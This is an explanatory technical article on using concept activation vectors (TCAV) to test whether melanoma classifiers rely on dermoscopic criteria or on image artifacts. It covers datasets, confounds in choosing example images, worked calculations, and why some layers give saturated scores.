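# Testing skin lesion classifiers for dermoscopic criteria and image artifacts with concept activation vectors

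## What the test asks, and the dermoscopy needed to follow it

A melanoma classifier is a neural network that takes an image of a skin lesion and returns a score for melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. Its developers train it on images with known diagnoses, without specifying which properties of an image it should use. Good results on test images therefore do not show whether a high melanoma score is based on something a dermatologist would name, such as irregular streaks at the lesion's edge, or on something else in the picture that happens to occur with melanoma.

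Some classifiers rely on dermoscopic criteria, some on image artifacts, and some on both. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, describe DeGrave and colleagues' audit of five dermatology classifiers. The classifiers relied on lesion pigmentation, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Surgical ink markings on the skin reduced a certified network's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly classifies as benign, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

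Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is one way to measure how far a trained network's prediction depends on a chosen concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, mainly using everyday photographs. For example, they measured how far the prediction "zebra" depends on stripes. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) applied it to dermoscopy in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, as far as they knew for the first time. The concepts they tested were the structures that dermatologists look for, so understanding their results requires knowing what those structures are.

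### Dermoscopy and the seven-point checklist

The outermost layer of the skin reflects much of the light that hits it, and the glare hides the deeper parts of a mole from the naked eye. A dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with its own light source, removes this glare. DermNet's *introduction to dermoscopy* (2008) gives its magnification as 10 to 14 times.

dermoscopedia's *Principles of Dermoscopy* describes two designs. Non-polarised instruments press a glass plate against the skin over a film of alcohol, gel or oil that bends light about as much as skin does, so that little reflects at the surface. Polarised instruments send out light that vibrates in one direction and block whatever returns unchanged. Surface glare returns unchanged, while light that has scattered deeper in the skin does not, and so it gets through. The two designs favour different structures. Blood vessels stand out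 better under polarised light and a blue-white veil under non-polarised light, so what an image shows depends partly on the instrument.

Dermatologists have several schemes for turning these structures into a decision. The seven-point checklist, which Argenziano and colleagues published in 1998, matters most for TCAV because a public image set, Derm7pt, has expert labels for all seven criteria. Argenziano's group tested the criteria on 342 lesions, of which 117 were melanomas and 225 were atypical naevi (benign moles with an irregular look). As dermoscopedia's *The seven-point checklist & melanoma incognito* explains, each criterion's points depend on its odds ratio, which is the odds of finding it in a melanoma divided by the odds of finding it in a naevus. Criteria with a ratio above 5 are major and count for two points, while the others are minor and count for one.

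The descriptions below of the forms that score points follow *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* (Tognetti, Cartocci and colleagues, 2021). The descriptions of the benign forms of pigment network, streaks, and dots and globules follow Lucieri and colleagues.

| Criterion | Points | Form that scores | Form that does not score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | A grid of pigmented lines that vary in colour, thickness and spacing, spread unevenly over the lesion | Typical pigment network: an even, symmetric grid |
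| Blue-white veil | 2 | An irregular blue patch without structure, under a whitish haze like ground glass | None; presence alone scores |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 | Vessels of two or more shapes (dotted, hairpin, corkscrew and others), or milky-red areas, outside any regression structure | Other vessel patterns |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | Brown to black lines or finger-like projections at the edge, of uneven thickness and length | Regular streaks, evenly placed around the edge |
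| Irregular dots and globules | 1 | Round to oval brown or black spots of varied size, scattered unevenly | Similar spots in a symmetric arrangement, or dots at the centre or on the lines of the pigment network |
| Irregular blotches | 1 | More than one dark area without structure, or a single one off centre | A single central blotch |
| Regression structures | 1 | White scar-like areas, blue pepper-like granules, or both | None; presence alone scores |

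Names vary a little between sources. Rahman and colleagues, for example, write "pigmentation" for the blotches and "vascular structures" for the vessels.

The mere presence of a pigment network, streaks, dots and globules, or blotches is not a warning sign. Many harmless moles have a pigment network, and dermatologists worry when it is uneven. This matters for any test built on example images, because images of "streaks" and images of "irregular streaks" represent different concepts with different clinical meanings.

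A total of 3 or more makes a lesion suspicious. For example, a hypothetical lesion might have an atypical pigment network, a few irregular streaks along its lower edge, a symmetric cluster of similar globules and one central blotch. The pigment network adds two points and the streaks add one. The globules and the blotch add none because they are regular. The total is 3, so the lesion is suspicious, but without the streaks it would score 2 and would not be suspicious.

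At this threshold the checklist caught 95% of melanomas and correctly classed 75% of benign lesions as benign. A later, simplified version requires only one criterion, and dermoscopedia reports that it catches 85 to 93% of melanomas but correctly classes only 45 to 48% of benign lesions. Requiring fewer criteria cannot reduce the number of melanomas caught among the same lesions, so the two sets of figures presumably come from different samples. An unrelated clinical checklist has nearly the same name. The version in the review *Melanoma Skin Cancer* scores changes in size, shape and colour along with signs such as itching and bleeding, and needs no dermatoscope.

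The seven criteria are good evidence about a lesion, but they do not settle the diagnosis. One of dermoscopedia's examples is an early melanoma that shows only regression structures, which are worth one point. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the problem across the 1,011 cases of Derm7pt. The expert labels form 305 distinct combinations, and 50 of these contain both melanomas and other lesions, so no rule that uses only these labels could get more than 92.1% of the cases right. Irregular streaks alone are also inconclusive. About 61% of the images that have them are melanomas, compared with 25% of the whole set. A network that responds to something beyond the checklist may therefore be using other diagnostic information in the lesion rather than an artifact.

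### What a network computes

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which calculates a new list from the previous one using weighted sums and a few simple operations. Training adjusts the weights so that the final output matches the known diagnoses as closely as possible.

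An image's activations at a layer are the numbers that the layer produces for that image. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, and later ones respond to larger and more complex patterns. An individual activation need not correspond to anything a person could name. We can think of the activations as coordinates. A layer with a thousand activations places each image at a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and images that the network treats alike tend to lie near each other.

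The network finally computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. TCAV uses the logit because probabilities near 0 and 1 barely change when the logit does. In a network with a single melanoma logit, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and raising the logit from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998.

### The idea of the test, with irregular streaks

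Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier's melanoma score depends on irregular streaks. The network was not trained to label streaks, so it has no output for them. The analyst collects images in which experts have marked irregular streaks (the concept set) and images without them (the negative set), runs both through the trained network, and records the activations at one chosen layer. Each image corresponds to a point in that layer's activation space. If the network detects streaks at all, the two groups of points should lie somewhat apart, and a linear classifier can find the direction from the images without streaks towards those with them. This direction is called the concept activation vector (CAV).

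The analyst then takes a new set of melanoma images. For each image, the test calculates whether the melanoma logit would rise or fall if the layer's activations moved a very small distance along the CAV, in the direction of more "streakiness". The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which the logit would rise, so 170 melanomas out of 200 would give a score of 0.85.

The score counts only the direction of the change, so a tiny rise weighs as much as a large one. A score of 0.85 means that the effect is consistent across melanomas, but it may be small. The score also applies only to the layer from which the analyst took the activations. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept can appear to be present at some layers and absent at others.

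### Why a heat map does not answer the question

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly the output depends on it. On a dermoscopic image, it might highlight the lower edge of a lesion. This shows the dermatologist where the network responds but not which property it responds to, because the same few millimetres may hold irregular streaks, the fringe of an atypical pigment network and a dark blotch. Lucieri and colleagues argue that heat maps suit skin lesions poorly partly because the relevant structures overlap and spread over the whole image, whereas a car's headlights and tyres are in separate places. Other properties, such as the colour balance that DeGrave and colleagues found to influence real classifiers, apply to the whole image and have no specific location.

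Heat maps can mislead even when the features a network might be using are in separate parts of the picture. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it had learned to use. If its accuracy held up, it had been using the image. They showed heat maps from two of these networks to 50 people and asked how much the image and the caption had each mattered to the network. People viewing the maps answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study was small and used two kinds of heat map, but distinguishing an image from a caption in its own strip at the bottom should be easier than distinguishing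 streaks from the pigment network they run out of.

A heat map can be useful in dermoscopy when the highlighted feature is easy to identify, such as a ruler well clear of the lesion. But each map describes only one image, so someone who wants to know about melanomas in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. A TCAV score summarizes the whole class in one number.

### Readable, sensitive, used

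Reports of TCAV results tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

A concept is *readable* from a layer if a simple classifier, given only the activations there, can separate images with the concept from images without it. The evidence is the classifier's accuracy on images held back from its training. Kim and colleagues found that colours are readable at every layer of the networks they examined. Readability doesn't depend on which class is being studied, so it cannot show that a particular class's score depends on colour; later layers might not use the colour information.

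TCAV measures whether the output is *sensitive* to a concept's direction, meaning that moving the layer's activations along the CAV changes the logit. Whether that direction represents only irregular streaks depends on the images used to compute the CAV.

A network *uses* a concept if adding or removing the concept changes the output while everything else in the image stays the same. Establishing this requires changing the image or working with a network whose target is known beforehand. The test on pictures without captions was a check of this kind, and the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks had used. However, streaks can't be removed from a melanoma as easily as a caption can be left out of a photograph.

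The abstract of Lucieri and colleagues' study covers readability, sensitivity and use. Their concept classifiers beat a random baseline on Derm7pt, which shows that the criteria can be read from the network's activations. Their TCAV scores mostly ran in the direction dermatology would predict, which is evidence that the network's output is sensitive to the criteria. From these scores they infer that the network "makes use of disease-related concepts in the correct way", but neither measurement establishes use by itself.

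The gap matters because the criteria often occur together. TCAV measures association, as Rahman and colleagues stress, so a high score for one criterion can come from the classifier's response to another. In the Derm7pt counts of Nápoles and colleagues, 134 of the 251 images with irregular streaks (53%) also show an atypical pigment network, compared with 23% of the whole set. A direction learned from the streak images will therefore tend to point partly towards atypical pigment network, and a classifier that responds only to the pigment network could get a high TCAV score for streaks.

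## Choosing example images for each criterion

A CAV encodes whatever separates the two sets of images used to derive it. The analyst names it after the label on the concept set, and Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that doing so assumes the label fully describes what the vector encodes. An analyst who doubts a concept set for stripes or colours can collect another. Expert labels for dermoscopic criteria are much scarcer, and Lucieri and colleagues relied on two public collections, Derm7pt and PH2.

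### Derm7pt and PH2

Derm7pt's images come from the Atlas of Dermoscopy, which Argenziano and colleagues made to train doctors to recognise the criteria. Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues, including Argenziano, released the images and labels to researchers with their 2018 paper, *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets*. Nearly all of the 1,011 cases have both a dermoscopic image and an ordinary photograph of the lesion. TCAV tests use the dermoscopic images.

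Derm7pt is drawn from an atlas, so its lesion frequencies do not represent those in a clinic. It contains 252 melanomas, 575 naevi and 184 other lesions, according to the label counts in Kawahara (2019), *Diagnosing Skin Lesions from Images with Convolutional Neural Networks*. The other lesions include 45 seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths, and 42 basal cell carcinomas, a different skin cancer. A quarter of the cases are melanomas, compared with 11% in HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images.

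PH2, released by Mendonça and colleagues in 2013, is smaller and simpler. It has 200 dermoscopic images: 80 common naevi, 80 atypical naevi and 40 melanomas. Its labels cover five of the seven checklist criteria (all but vessels and blotches), as well as asymmetry and colours.

Most of the labels have more than two values, but a concept set needs a yes or a no. Derm7pt records a pigment network as absent, typical or atypical, and gives vessels one of eight values. Kawahara merges rare values that have a similar clinical meaning and score the same points. Dotted and linear irregular vessels become "irregular", while arborising, comma-shaped, hairpin and wreath-like vessels, and any vessels within a regression structure, become "regular". In clinical descriptions, hairpin vessels can be part of an atypical vascular pattern, but the merged Derm7pt labels count them as harmless, so a concept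 set built from these labels is narrower than the criterion it is named after.

Aslam and colleagues made eight concepts from Derm7pt, with 70 images each: the regular and irregular forms of pigment network, streaks, dots and globules, and blotches. Lucieri and colleagues also tested broader concepts, such as "streaks" of either kind. In the table, the counts for all of Derm7pt and for PH2 come from Kawahara. The middle column comes from Lucieri and colleagues, who used only melanomas and naevi and counted 823 of them, four fewer than the total from Kawahara's figures. A dash means the study or the labels do not cover the concept.

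| Concept | Derm7pt, all 1,011 | Derm7pt, 823 melanomas and naevi | PH2, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | 381 | 335 | 84 |
| Atypical pigment network | 230 | 216 | 116 |
| Regular streaks | 107 | 96 | – |
| Irregular streaks | 251 | 237 | – |
| Streaks of either kind | 358 | 333 | 30 |
| Regular dots and globules | 334 | 300 | 54 |
| Irregular dots and globules | 448 | 390 | 59 |
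| Blue-white veil | 195 | 182 | 36 |
| Regression structures | 253 | 233 | 25 |
| Regular blotches | 118 | – | – |
| Irregular blotches | 305 | – | – |
| Regular vessels | 117 | – | – |
| Irregular vessels | 71 | – | – |

Some of these sets are very small. PH2 has 25 images with regression and 30 with streaks, and it doesn't record whether the streaks are regular. Even Derm7pt has only 96 melanomas and naevi with regular streaks. In a layer with a thousand activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate two sets of 25 images perfectly, even if their labels are meaningless. Only its accuracy on images held out from training shows whether it has learned anything meaningful, and a small set leaves few images to hold out.

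### What the negative set decides

Each concept set also needs a set of negative images for contrast. For irregular streaks, the negatives could be the 653 images without streaks, the 107 with regular streaks, both groups together, or a random draw from the whole collection. There are fewer options for blue-white veil and regression because their labels don't include a benign form.

Pigment network illustrates how much the choice of example images matters. The arithmetic is simplest for the pattern CAV, which Aslam and colleagues use under the name SignalCAV. It points from the average activations of the negative set to those of the concept set. A, T and N stand for the average activations of Derm7pt images with an atypical network, a typical network and no network.

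When typical networks are the negatives, the direction is A − T. Images in both sets contain a network, so the test measures whether the melanoma logit rises as the network becomes less even. The checklist scores this same distinction between typical and atypical networks.

With network-free images as negatives, the direction is A − N, where A, T and N stand for images with an atypical network, a typical network and no network. This equals (A − T) + (T − N), so it includes the change from no network to a typical one. If a classifier treats a typical network as a sign of a naevus, as dermatologists do, its melanoma logit falls along T − N, which can cancel the rise along A − T. A classifier that treats networks as the checklist does could therefore get a low TCAV score for "atypical network".

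Using images without a network as negatives also mixes lesion type into the concept direction. By the counts above, 128 of the 400 Derm7pt images without a network (32%) show lesions other than melanomas and naevi, compared with 14 of the 230 with an atypical network (6%). The direction therefore points partly from other lesions, such as keratoses and vascular lesions, towards naevi and melanomas. Lucieri and colleagues avoided this by excluding the other lesions.

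A random draw from Derm7pt mixes all three kinds of image: about 23% have an atypical network, 38% a typical one and 40% none. The direction is then 0.77(A − T) + 0.40(T − N). It measures how lesions with an atypical network differ from the collection's average lesion, so it changes with the collection's make-up. Random images from a different collection would also add differences between the collections, such as the camera and the lighting. The original TCAV method used general example images from outside the classifier's domain, and Lucieri and colleagues replaced them with dermoscopic images for both sets.

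The description of a negative set can be ambiguous. Aslam and colleagues pooled images in which the corresponding criterion is absent into a "universal" negative set. If all eight concepts share this set, an image with an atypical network but no streaks could be used as a negative example for atypical network. Nicolson and colleagues re-examined a published use of CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis and found that the choice of negative set could substantially change what a CAV meant.

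### The criteria go with the diagnosis

If the analyst simply compares images with irregular streaks to all other images in Derm7pt, the two sets differ almost as clearly in diagnosis as in streaks. About 61% of the 251 images with irregular streaks are melanomas (153 images). The other 99 of Derm7pt's 252 melanomas are among the remaining 760 images, where they make up 13%.

The same holds for the other strong criteria. The table uses the melanoma percentages that Nápoles and colleagues report. These are rounded, so the counts may be off by two or three.

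| Concept set | Images | Melanomas in the set | Melanomas among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular streaks | 251 | 153 (61%) | 99 of 760 (13%) |
| Blue-white veil | 195 | 121 (62%) | 131 of 816 (16%) |
| Atypical pigment network | 230 | 138 (60%) | 114 of 781 (15%) |
| Irregular dots and globules | 448 | 220 (49%) | 32 of 563 (6%) |

A simplified model shows what this does to the vector. Let the activations of an image be a sum of separate parts. S is the part that irregular streaks add, and D is the part that melanomas add whether or not they have streaks. If nothing else differs between the two sets, the difference of their averages is

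S + (0.61 − 0.13)D = S + 0.48D.

The CAV for "irregular streaks" contains 0.48 times the melanoma direction D. In any melanoma classifier that works, the melanoma logit rises along D, because training has made the network separate melanomas from other lesions. Suppose a classifier ignores streaks, so that moving along the streak direction S doesn't change the logit. Its sensitivity to the CAV is still 0.48 times its sensitivity to D, which is positive. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity for each image, so it can come close to 1 for a criterion that the classifier doesn't use.

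Real activations do not add up this neatly, and D may differ between melanomas, but the problem remains. Streaks are a sign of melanoma, so the association in the images is real. However, the test should measure whether the classifier's output depends on streaks, and a vector containing so much D produces a positive result for almost any classifier that can recognise melanoma. D also contains whatever else distinguishes the melanomas in this collection, which could include artifacts. Nápoles and colleagues cropped every Derm7pt image by hand, partly to remove artifacts at the borders.

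Keeping only melanomas and naevi doesn't help, because nearly all the melanomas remain. About 65% of the 237 images with irregular streaks are melanomas, compared with about 17% of the other 586, so the gap is still 48 percentage points.

Good accuracy on held-out images does not rule the problem out either. A linear classifier that recognised melanoma perfectly but had no information about streaks could label every melanoma "irregular streaks" and every other image "no irregular streaks". It would be right for 61% of the images with irregular streaks and 87% of those without, which is 74% accuracy on sets of equal size. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports more generally that CAVs from linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it.

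The strength of the confound also varies between collections. PH2 has only 40 melanomas, so they can make up at most 34% of its 116 images with an atypical network, compared with 60% in Derm7pt. Vectors learned for the same concept from different collections may therefore point in different directions. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared CAVs for 32 concepts learned from two collections of everyday images, ADE20k and Pascal. The paired vectors were on the whole not very similar, although they predicted the concepts well.

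### The criteria go with each other

An atypical pigment network appears in 53% of the images with irregular streaks and in 13% of those without. In the simplified model, this difference adds another term to the streak vector, equal to about 0.41 times the contribution of an atypical network. The association between blue-white veil and irregular dots and globules is even stronger, with the dots and globules appearing in 159 of the 195 images with a veil (82%) and in 35% of those without.

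Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors entangled. They define the CAV for one concept as entangled with a second concept if every image that shows the second lies further along the CAV than every image that doesn't. Real image sets are unlikely to meet this strict condition, but an analyst can check whether images with an atypical network lie further along the streak CAV on average. They also recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether they point in similar directions. They reviewed published uses of CAVs and list the study by Lucieri and colleagues among those that would have benefited from a check for entanglement.

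*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues on photographs of faces. Beards and neckties both appeared almost only in pictures of men, so their CAVs pointed in nearly the same direction. When the researchers steered an image generator along the "necktie" vector, it also added facial hair such as moustaches. If a method scores each concept separately, whatever the two share counts toward both scores.

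Entanglement between criteria and confounding with the diagnosis are separate problems. The figures from Nápoles and colleagues allow the Derm7pt images to be split by both streaks and pigment network:

| | Images | Melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular streaks and atypical network | 134 | 74% |
| Irregular streaks only | 117 | 46% |
| Atypical network only | 96 | 41% |
| Neither | 664 | 9% |

Lesions with irregular streaks are more often melanomas than lesions without them, both when the pigment network is atypical (74% against 41%) and when it is not (46% against 9%). An analyst who balances the images with and without streaks for pigment network will therefore still have two sets with different proportions of melanomas.

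### Identical criteria, different diagnoses

The criteria do not determine the diagnosis, however, so the two can be partly separated. Nápoles and colleagues measured the extent of this with rough-set analysis, which groups cases with identical descriptions and checks whether each group has a single outcome. Of the 305 combinations of labels in Derm7pt, 50 include both melanomas and other lesions. These 50 combinations cover 306 images, only 30% of the dataset, but include 136 of the 252 melanomas (54%).

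A rule that uses only the labels can classify at most 92.1% of the images correctly, because it must give every image in a group the same diagnosis. It can get all 705 images in the 255 uniform groups right. In the mixed groups, it does best by always choosing the group's more common diagnosis, which is correct for 226 of the 306 images, bringing the total to 931 of 1,011.

This ceiling is probably too high for new lesions, because the groups average about three images and a group of one is always uniform. But some of the conflicts may be labelling errors. In one pair, a melanoma and a seborrhoeic keratosis are both labelled as having hairpin vessels and none of the other six criteria. Nápoles and colleagues describe the melanoma as having irregular, diffuse pigmentation and fragmented vessels, which would give it different labels, though they say dermatologists would need to confirm this.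 Experts can also disagree about whether globules are regular.

The 92.1% ceiling on Derm7pt does not limit a TCAV test, because the classifier under test receives the whole image and could exceed that figure by using information that the labels leave out. TCAV uses the labels only to sort example images into sets. Labeling errors still matter, because a melanoma with an overlooked irregular blotch may end up among the negative examples for irregular blotches.

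Nápoles and colleagues offer a filtered version of Derm7pt, Derm7pt+, which drops all 306 conflicting images. It suits models that predict the diagnosis from the criteria alone, but it is a poor source of concept sets because it keeps only 116 melanomas, and none of them has the same labels as any other kind of lesion. A milder filter keeps all the melanomas and drops the 170 other lesions in the mixed groups, leaving 841 images, but it also removes benign lesions with melanoma-like labels, which an analyst most needs to tell a criterion from the diagnosis.

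The mixed groups contain 80 pairs, each pairing a melanoma with another lesion that has the same labels for all seven criteria. The average difference within these pairs estimates D with the labelled criteria held fixed. A streak CAV that points in nearly the same direction mostly represents the diagnosis.

### Remedies and their cost in images

The simplest remedy is to leave melanomas out of both sets. The vector then cannot separate melanomas from other lesions, because no melanomas were used to fit it. Another is to put the same number of melanomas in each set. For irregular streaks, the images without the criterion include only 99 melanomas, and the images with it include only 98 other lesions, so each set can have up to 99 melanomas and 98 other lesions.

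| Concept | Images with the concept | Left without melanomas | Left when both sets have the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular streaks | 251 | 98 | 197 |
| Blue-white veil | 195 | 74 | 195 |
| Atypical pigment network | 230 | 92 | 206 |
| Irregular dots and globules | 448 | 228 | 260 |

Balancing loses far fewer concept images. For blue-white veil it loses none, because enough melanomas lack a veil. The analyst has to count the melanomas in each set. Lucieri and colleagues reduced the larger set until the two matched in size, which does not by itself balance the diagnoses. The table assumes that every image without the concept can serve as a negative. If the negatives must have regular streaks, only 107 are available.

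Leaving out melanomas also changes what the example images represent. The 98 remaining images show irregular streaks in other lesions, and these may look different from the streaks in melanomas. Nápoles and colleagues note that irregular streaks together with irregular dots and globules also occur in pigmented Spitz naevi, which are benign moles that can resemble melanomas, so a streak set without melanomas may contain many of these naevi. Balanced sets include streaks from melanomas but don't account for differences between melanomas. Derm7pt's melanomas include 64 that have not grown below the outer layer of the skin and 28 that are thicker than 1.5 mm, and the thicker ones could be more common among the images that show a given criterion.

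Both remedies reduce the overlap between criteria but don't remove it. In the original set, an atypical network appears in 53% of the images with irregular streaks and 13% of those without. Excluding melanomas changes these shares to about 36% and 9%, and balancing the sets by diagnosis would change them to about 50% and 24%. With either remedy, the streak vector would still point partly towards pigment network.

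The most thorough remedy is to pair each image that has the criterion with one that lacks it but has the same diagnosis and is similar on the other criteria. For irregular streaks in Derm7pt, matching only on diagnosis and atypical network would leave about 190 pairs. Matching exactly on all six other criteria would leave far fewer, since the images are spread over 305 combinations.

Rahman and colleagues built pairs of this kind from ISIC 2020, a collection of about 33,000 dermoscopic images without expert labels for the criteria. They built the pairs to train matched controls, but such pairs could equally serve as concept and negative sets. They used a model trained on Derm7pt's expert labels to predict a value for each criterion. They then paired images with high values for one criterion with images with low values for it, requiring the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six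 criteria. This gave 190 training pairs for vessels, 154 for pigment network and 109 for blotches. They found only 37 for regression, below the minimum of 50 they had set in advance.

An earlier attempt without matching shows why they accepted such losses. They had formed two groups from the images in the highest and lowest quarters of predicted values for blue-white veil. Hardly any image in the collection had a clear veil. The groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vessels and, in the opposite direction, by 1.12 in pigment network. In the matched pairs, the chosen criterion differed by at least 2.31 standard deviations and no other criterion by more than 0.14. This balance holds only for the labels used in the matching. When Rahman and colleagues measured their matched groups with a different concept model, other criteria differed by up to 0.90 standard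 deviations.

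## Computing the concept vector and the TCAV score

Once the concept set and the negative set are ready, the analyst can compute a TCAV score without retraining the classifier. The analyst picks a layer and treats the network as two parts. The part up to that layer turns an image x into a list of activations, a(x), and the rest turns those activations into the logit of the class under test, h(a), here the melanoma logit. The procedure of Kim and colleagues then has five steps.

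1. Run both sets of images through the first part of the network and record a(x) for each image.
2. Fit a linear classifier to the recorded activations. It finds a list of weights u and a constant c for which u · a + c is positive for most concept images and negative for most of the others. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.
3. Take the normal of the classifier's boundary. The boundary consists of the points where u · a + c = 0, which form a line if the layer has two activations and a flat surface if it has more. The vector u stands at right angles to the boundary and points to the concept's side. Dividing u by its length gives the CAV, v.
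4. Take images of the class under test and compute the sensitivity of each one, s(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit changes with each activation. Its product with v is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations move along the CAV.
5. Divide the number of images with s(x) > 0 by the total number of images. The result is the TCAV score.

The images in step 4 need a diagnosis but no concept labels. Rahman and colleagues ran the test on 166 melanomas and again on 166 benign lesions, using the melanoma logit both times. Drawing new example images changes the CAV somewhat, so analysts usually repeat the procedure and average the scores, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes.

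### A worked example with two activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a1 and a2, and the rest of the network computes the melanoma logit as

h = a1·a2 − a2.

Suppose also that the CAV for irregular streaks points along (1, −1), so that images with streaks tend to have a higher a1 and a lower a2. The logit changes at rate a2 as a1 rises and at rate a1 − 1 as a2 rises, so the gradient is (a2, a1 − 1). The sensitivity is therefore

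s = a2 − (a1 − 1) = a2 − a1 + 1.

Five melanoma images give these results:

| Activations | Logit | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | −1 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | (2, 3) | −1 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. The vector (1, −1) has length 1.41. Rescaling it to length 1 would divide every sensitivity by 1.41 without changing any signs, so the score would stay the same.

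The sign of the sensitivity differs between images because the logit contains the product a1·a2, so the effect of changing one activation depends on the other. The sign can differ even between images with the same logit. The images at (2, 2) and (3, 1) both have a logit of 2, but their sensitivities are 1 and −1.

### Layers of a real network

A convolutional layer's activations form a grid over the image, and the layer computes the same features, called channels, at every grid position. Streaks at the left and right edges of a lesion therefore raise the same channels at different grid positions.

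Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into one list. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last block of the image network ResNet-50 has a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 activations. Rahman and colleagues instead average each channel over the grid, leaving 2,048 numbers, and add up the gradient over the same positions. Their sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations at every position move along the CAV by the same amount.

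Averaging discards the location of a structure, so two lesions with similar streaks in different places have more similar activations. It also gives the linear classifier far fewer parameters to fit, which helps with concept sets as small as those from Derm7pt.

### Why some layers give only 0 or 1

At some layers the gradient cannot differ between images. Aslam and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the network has an affine head, meaning that everything after the tested layer amounts to a weighted sum plus a constant. The proof is short. Write the head as

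h(a) = w · a + b,

where w is the list of weights and b the constant. The gradient of h is w, whatever the activations are, so

s(x) = w · v for every image x.

If w · v is positive, every image has a positive sensitivity and the TCAV score is 1. If it is zero or negative, no image does and the score is 0.

This score depends only on the angle between the CAV and the weights. Changing the number of melanoma images, or replacing them with images of something else, would not change it.

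For example, suppose the logit is 3·a1 + a2, so w = (3, 1). The direction (0.4, −1) gives every image a sensitivity of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the score is 1. The direction (0.3, −1) gives every image a sensitivity of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the score is 0. The two directions are only about 5 degrees apart, and both are almost at right angles to w, so moving along either one barely affects the logit. A small change in the example images could turn one direction into the other and move the score from 1 to 0.

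Many image classifiers have an affine head. ResNet, Inception and DenseNet average the last grid of activations over its positions and pass the averages to a linear layer, so the theorem covers their average-pooling layer. Some networks also apply dropout there, which switches off random activations during training but does nothing when the trained network classifies an image.

The theorem also covers the output of the last convolutional block in ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, because only average pooling and a linear layer follow it, and an average is a weighted sum. Every run by Rahman and colleagues at these layers gave a score of exactly 0 or 1, which also explains the saturated scores they obtained with the Captum software library.

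In a network with a single melanoma logit, replacing the logit with the melanoma probability p does not change the TCAV score. The sensitivity becomes p(1 − p)(w · v), and p(1 − p) is always positive, so the sensitivity keeps the same sign for every image.

Averaging over repeated runs can hide the problem. Suppose an analyst fits 20 CAVs for irregular streaks at such a layer and reports a mean score of 0.85. This means that the example images produced a CAV with a positive product with w in 17 of the 20 runs, not that 85% of melanomas respond to streaks. The mean contains no information about differences between melanomas.

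At these layers, w · v, or the cosine of the angle between w and v, is more useful to report than the TCAV score because it gives both the direction of the effect and how closely the CAV lines up with the weights. With an affine head, moving the activations a distance d along the CAV changes the logit by exactly d(w · v), however large d is. Rahman and colleagues used the cosine between the gradient and the CAV to break ties between concepts with the same mean score.

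Other networks have a non-linear step near the end. The language model RoBERTa has one inside its final classification head, so Aslam and colleagues had to take activations after that step for the theorem to apply. Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 rescale each image's activations after the last block, so the gradient can vary between images.

### Choosing a layer

The TCAV score can reflect differences between melanomas only if the chosen layer has non-linear steps after it. A linear classifier must also be able to detect the concept from that layer's activations. To check this, Kim and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues each trained the classifier on three quarters of the example images and tested it on the rest.

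Middle layers often meet both conditions. Lucieri and colleagues used mixed_6h, a middle layer followed by several more blocks, in an Inception v4 network. Rahman and colleagues tested two layers in each network, one in the middle and one at the end.

The best layer probably differs between criteria, since later layers respond to more complex patterns. Blue-white veil can be recognised partly by its colour, while telling irregular streaks from regular ones requires comparing structures around the whole edge of the lesion. Kim and colleagues suggest that scores from layers close to the output reflect a more direct influence on the prediction. A low score at an early layer can mean only that the network does not yet represent the concept there.

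If several layers are plausible, an analyst who picks one after seeing the scores can choose the layer that gives the result they prefer. Choosing the layers in advance and reporting the scores for all of them avoids this.

Aslam and colleagues instead propose using the score at the penultimate layer in place of scores at the last few layers before it, because it needs only the product w · v and is much faster to compute. To check the substitution, they measured agreement between layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference in TCAV scores. Their tests included melanoma classifiers trained on the ISIC 2019 image collection, with concepts from Derm7pt. The table gives the agreement with the penultimate layer for pattern CAVs, starting with the nearest of the five layers they tested in each network.

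| Network | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.903 | 0.885 |
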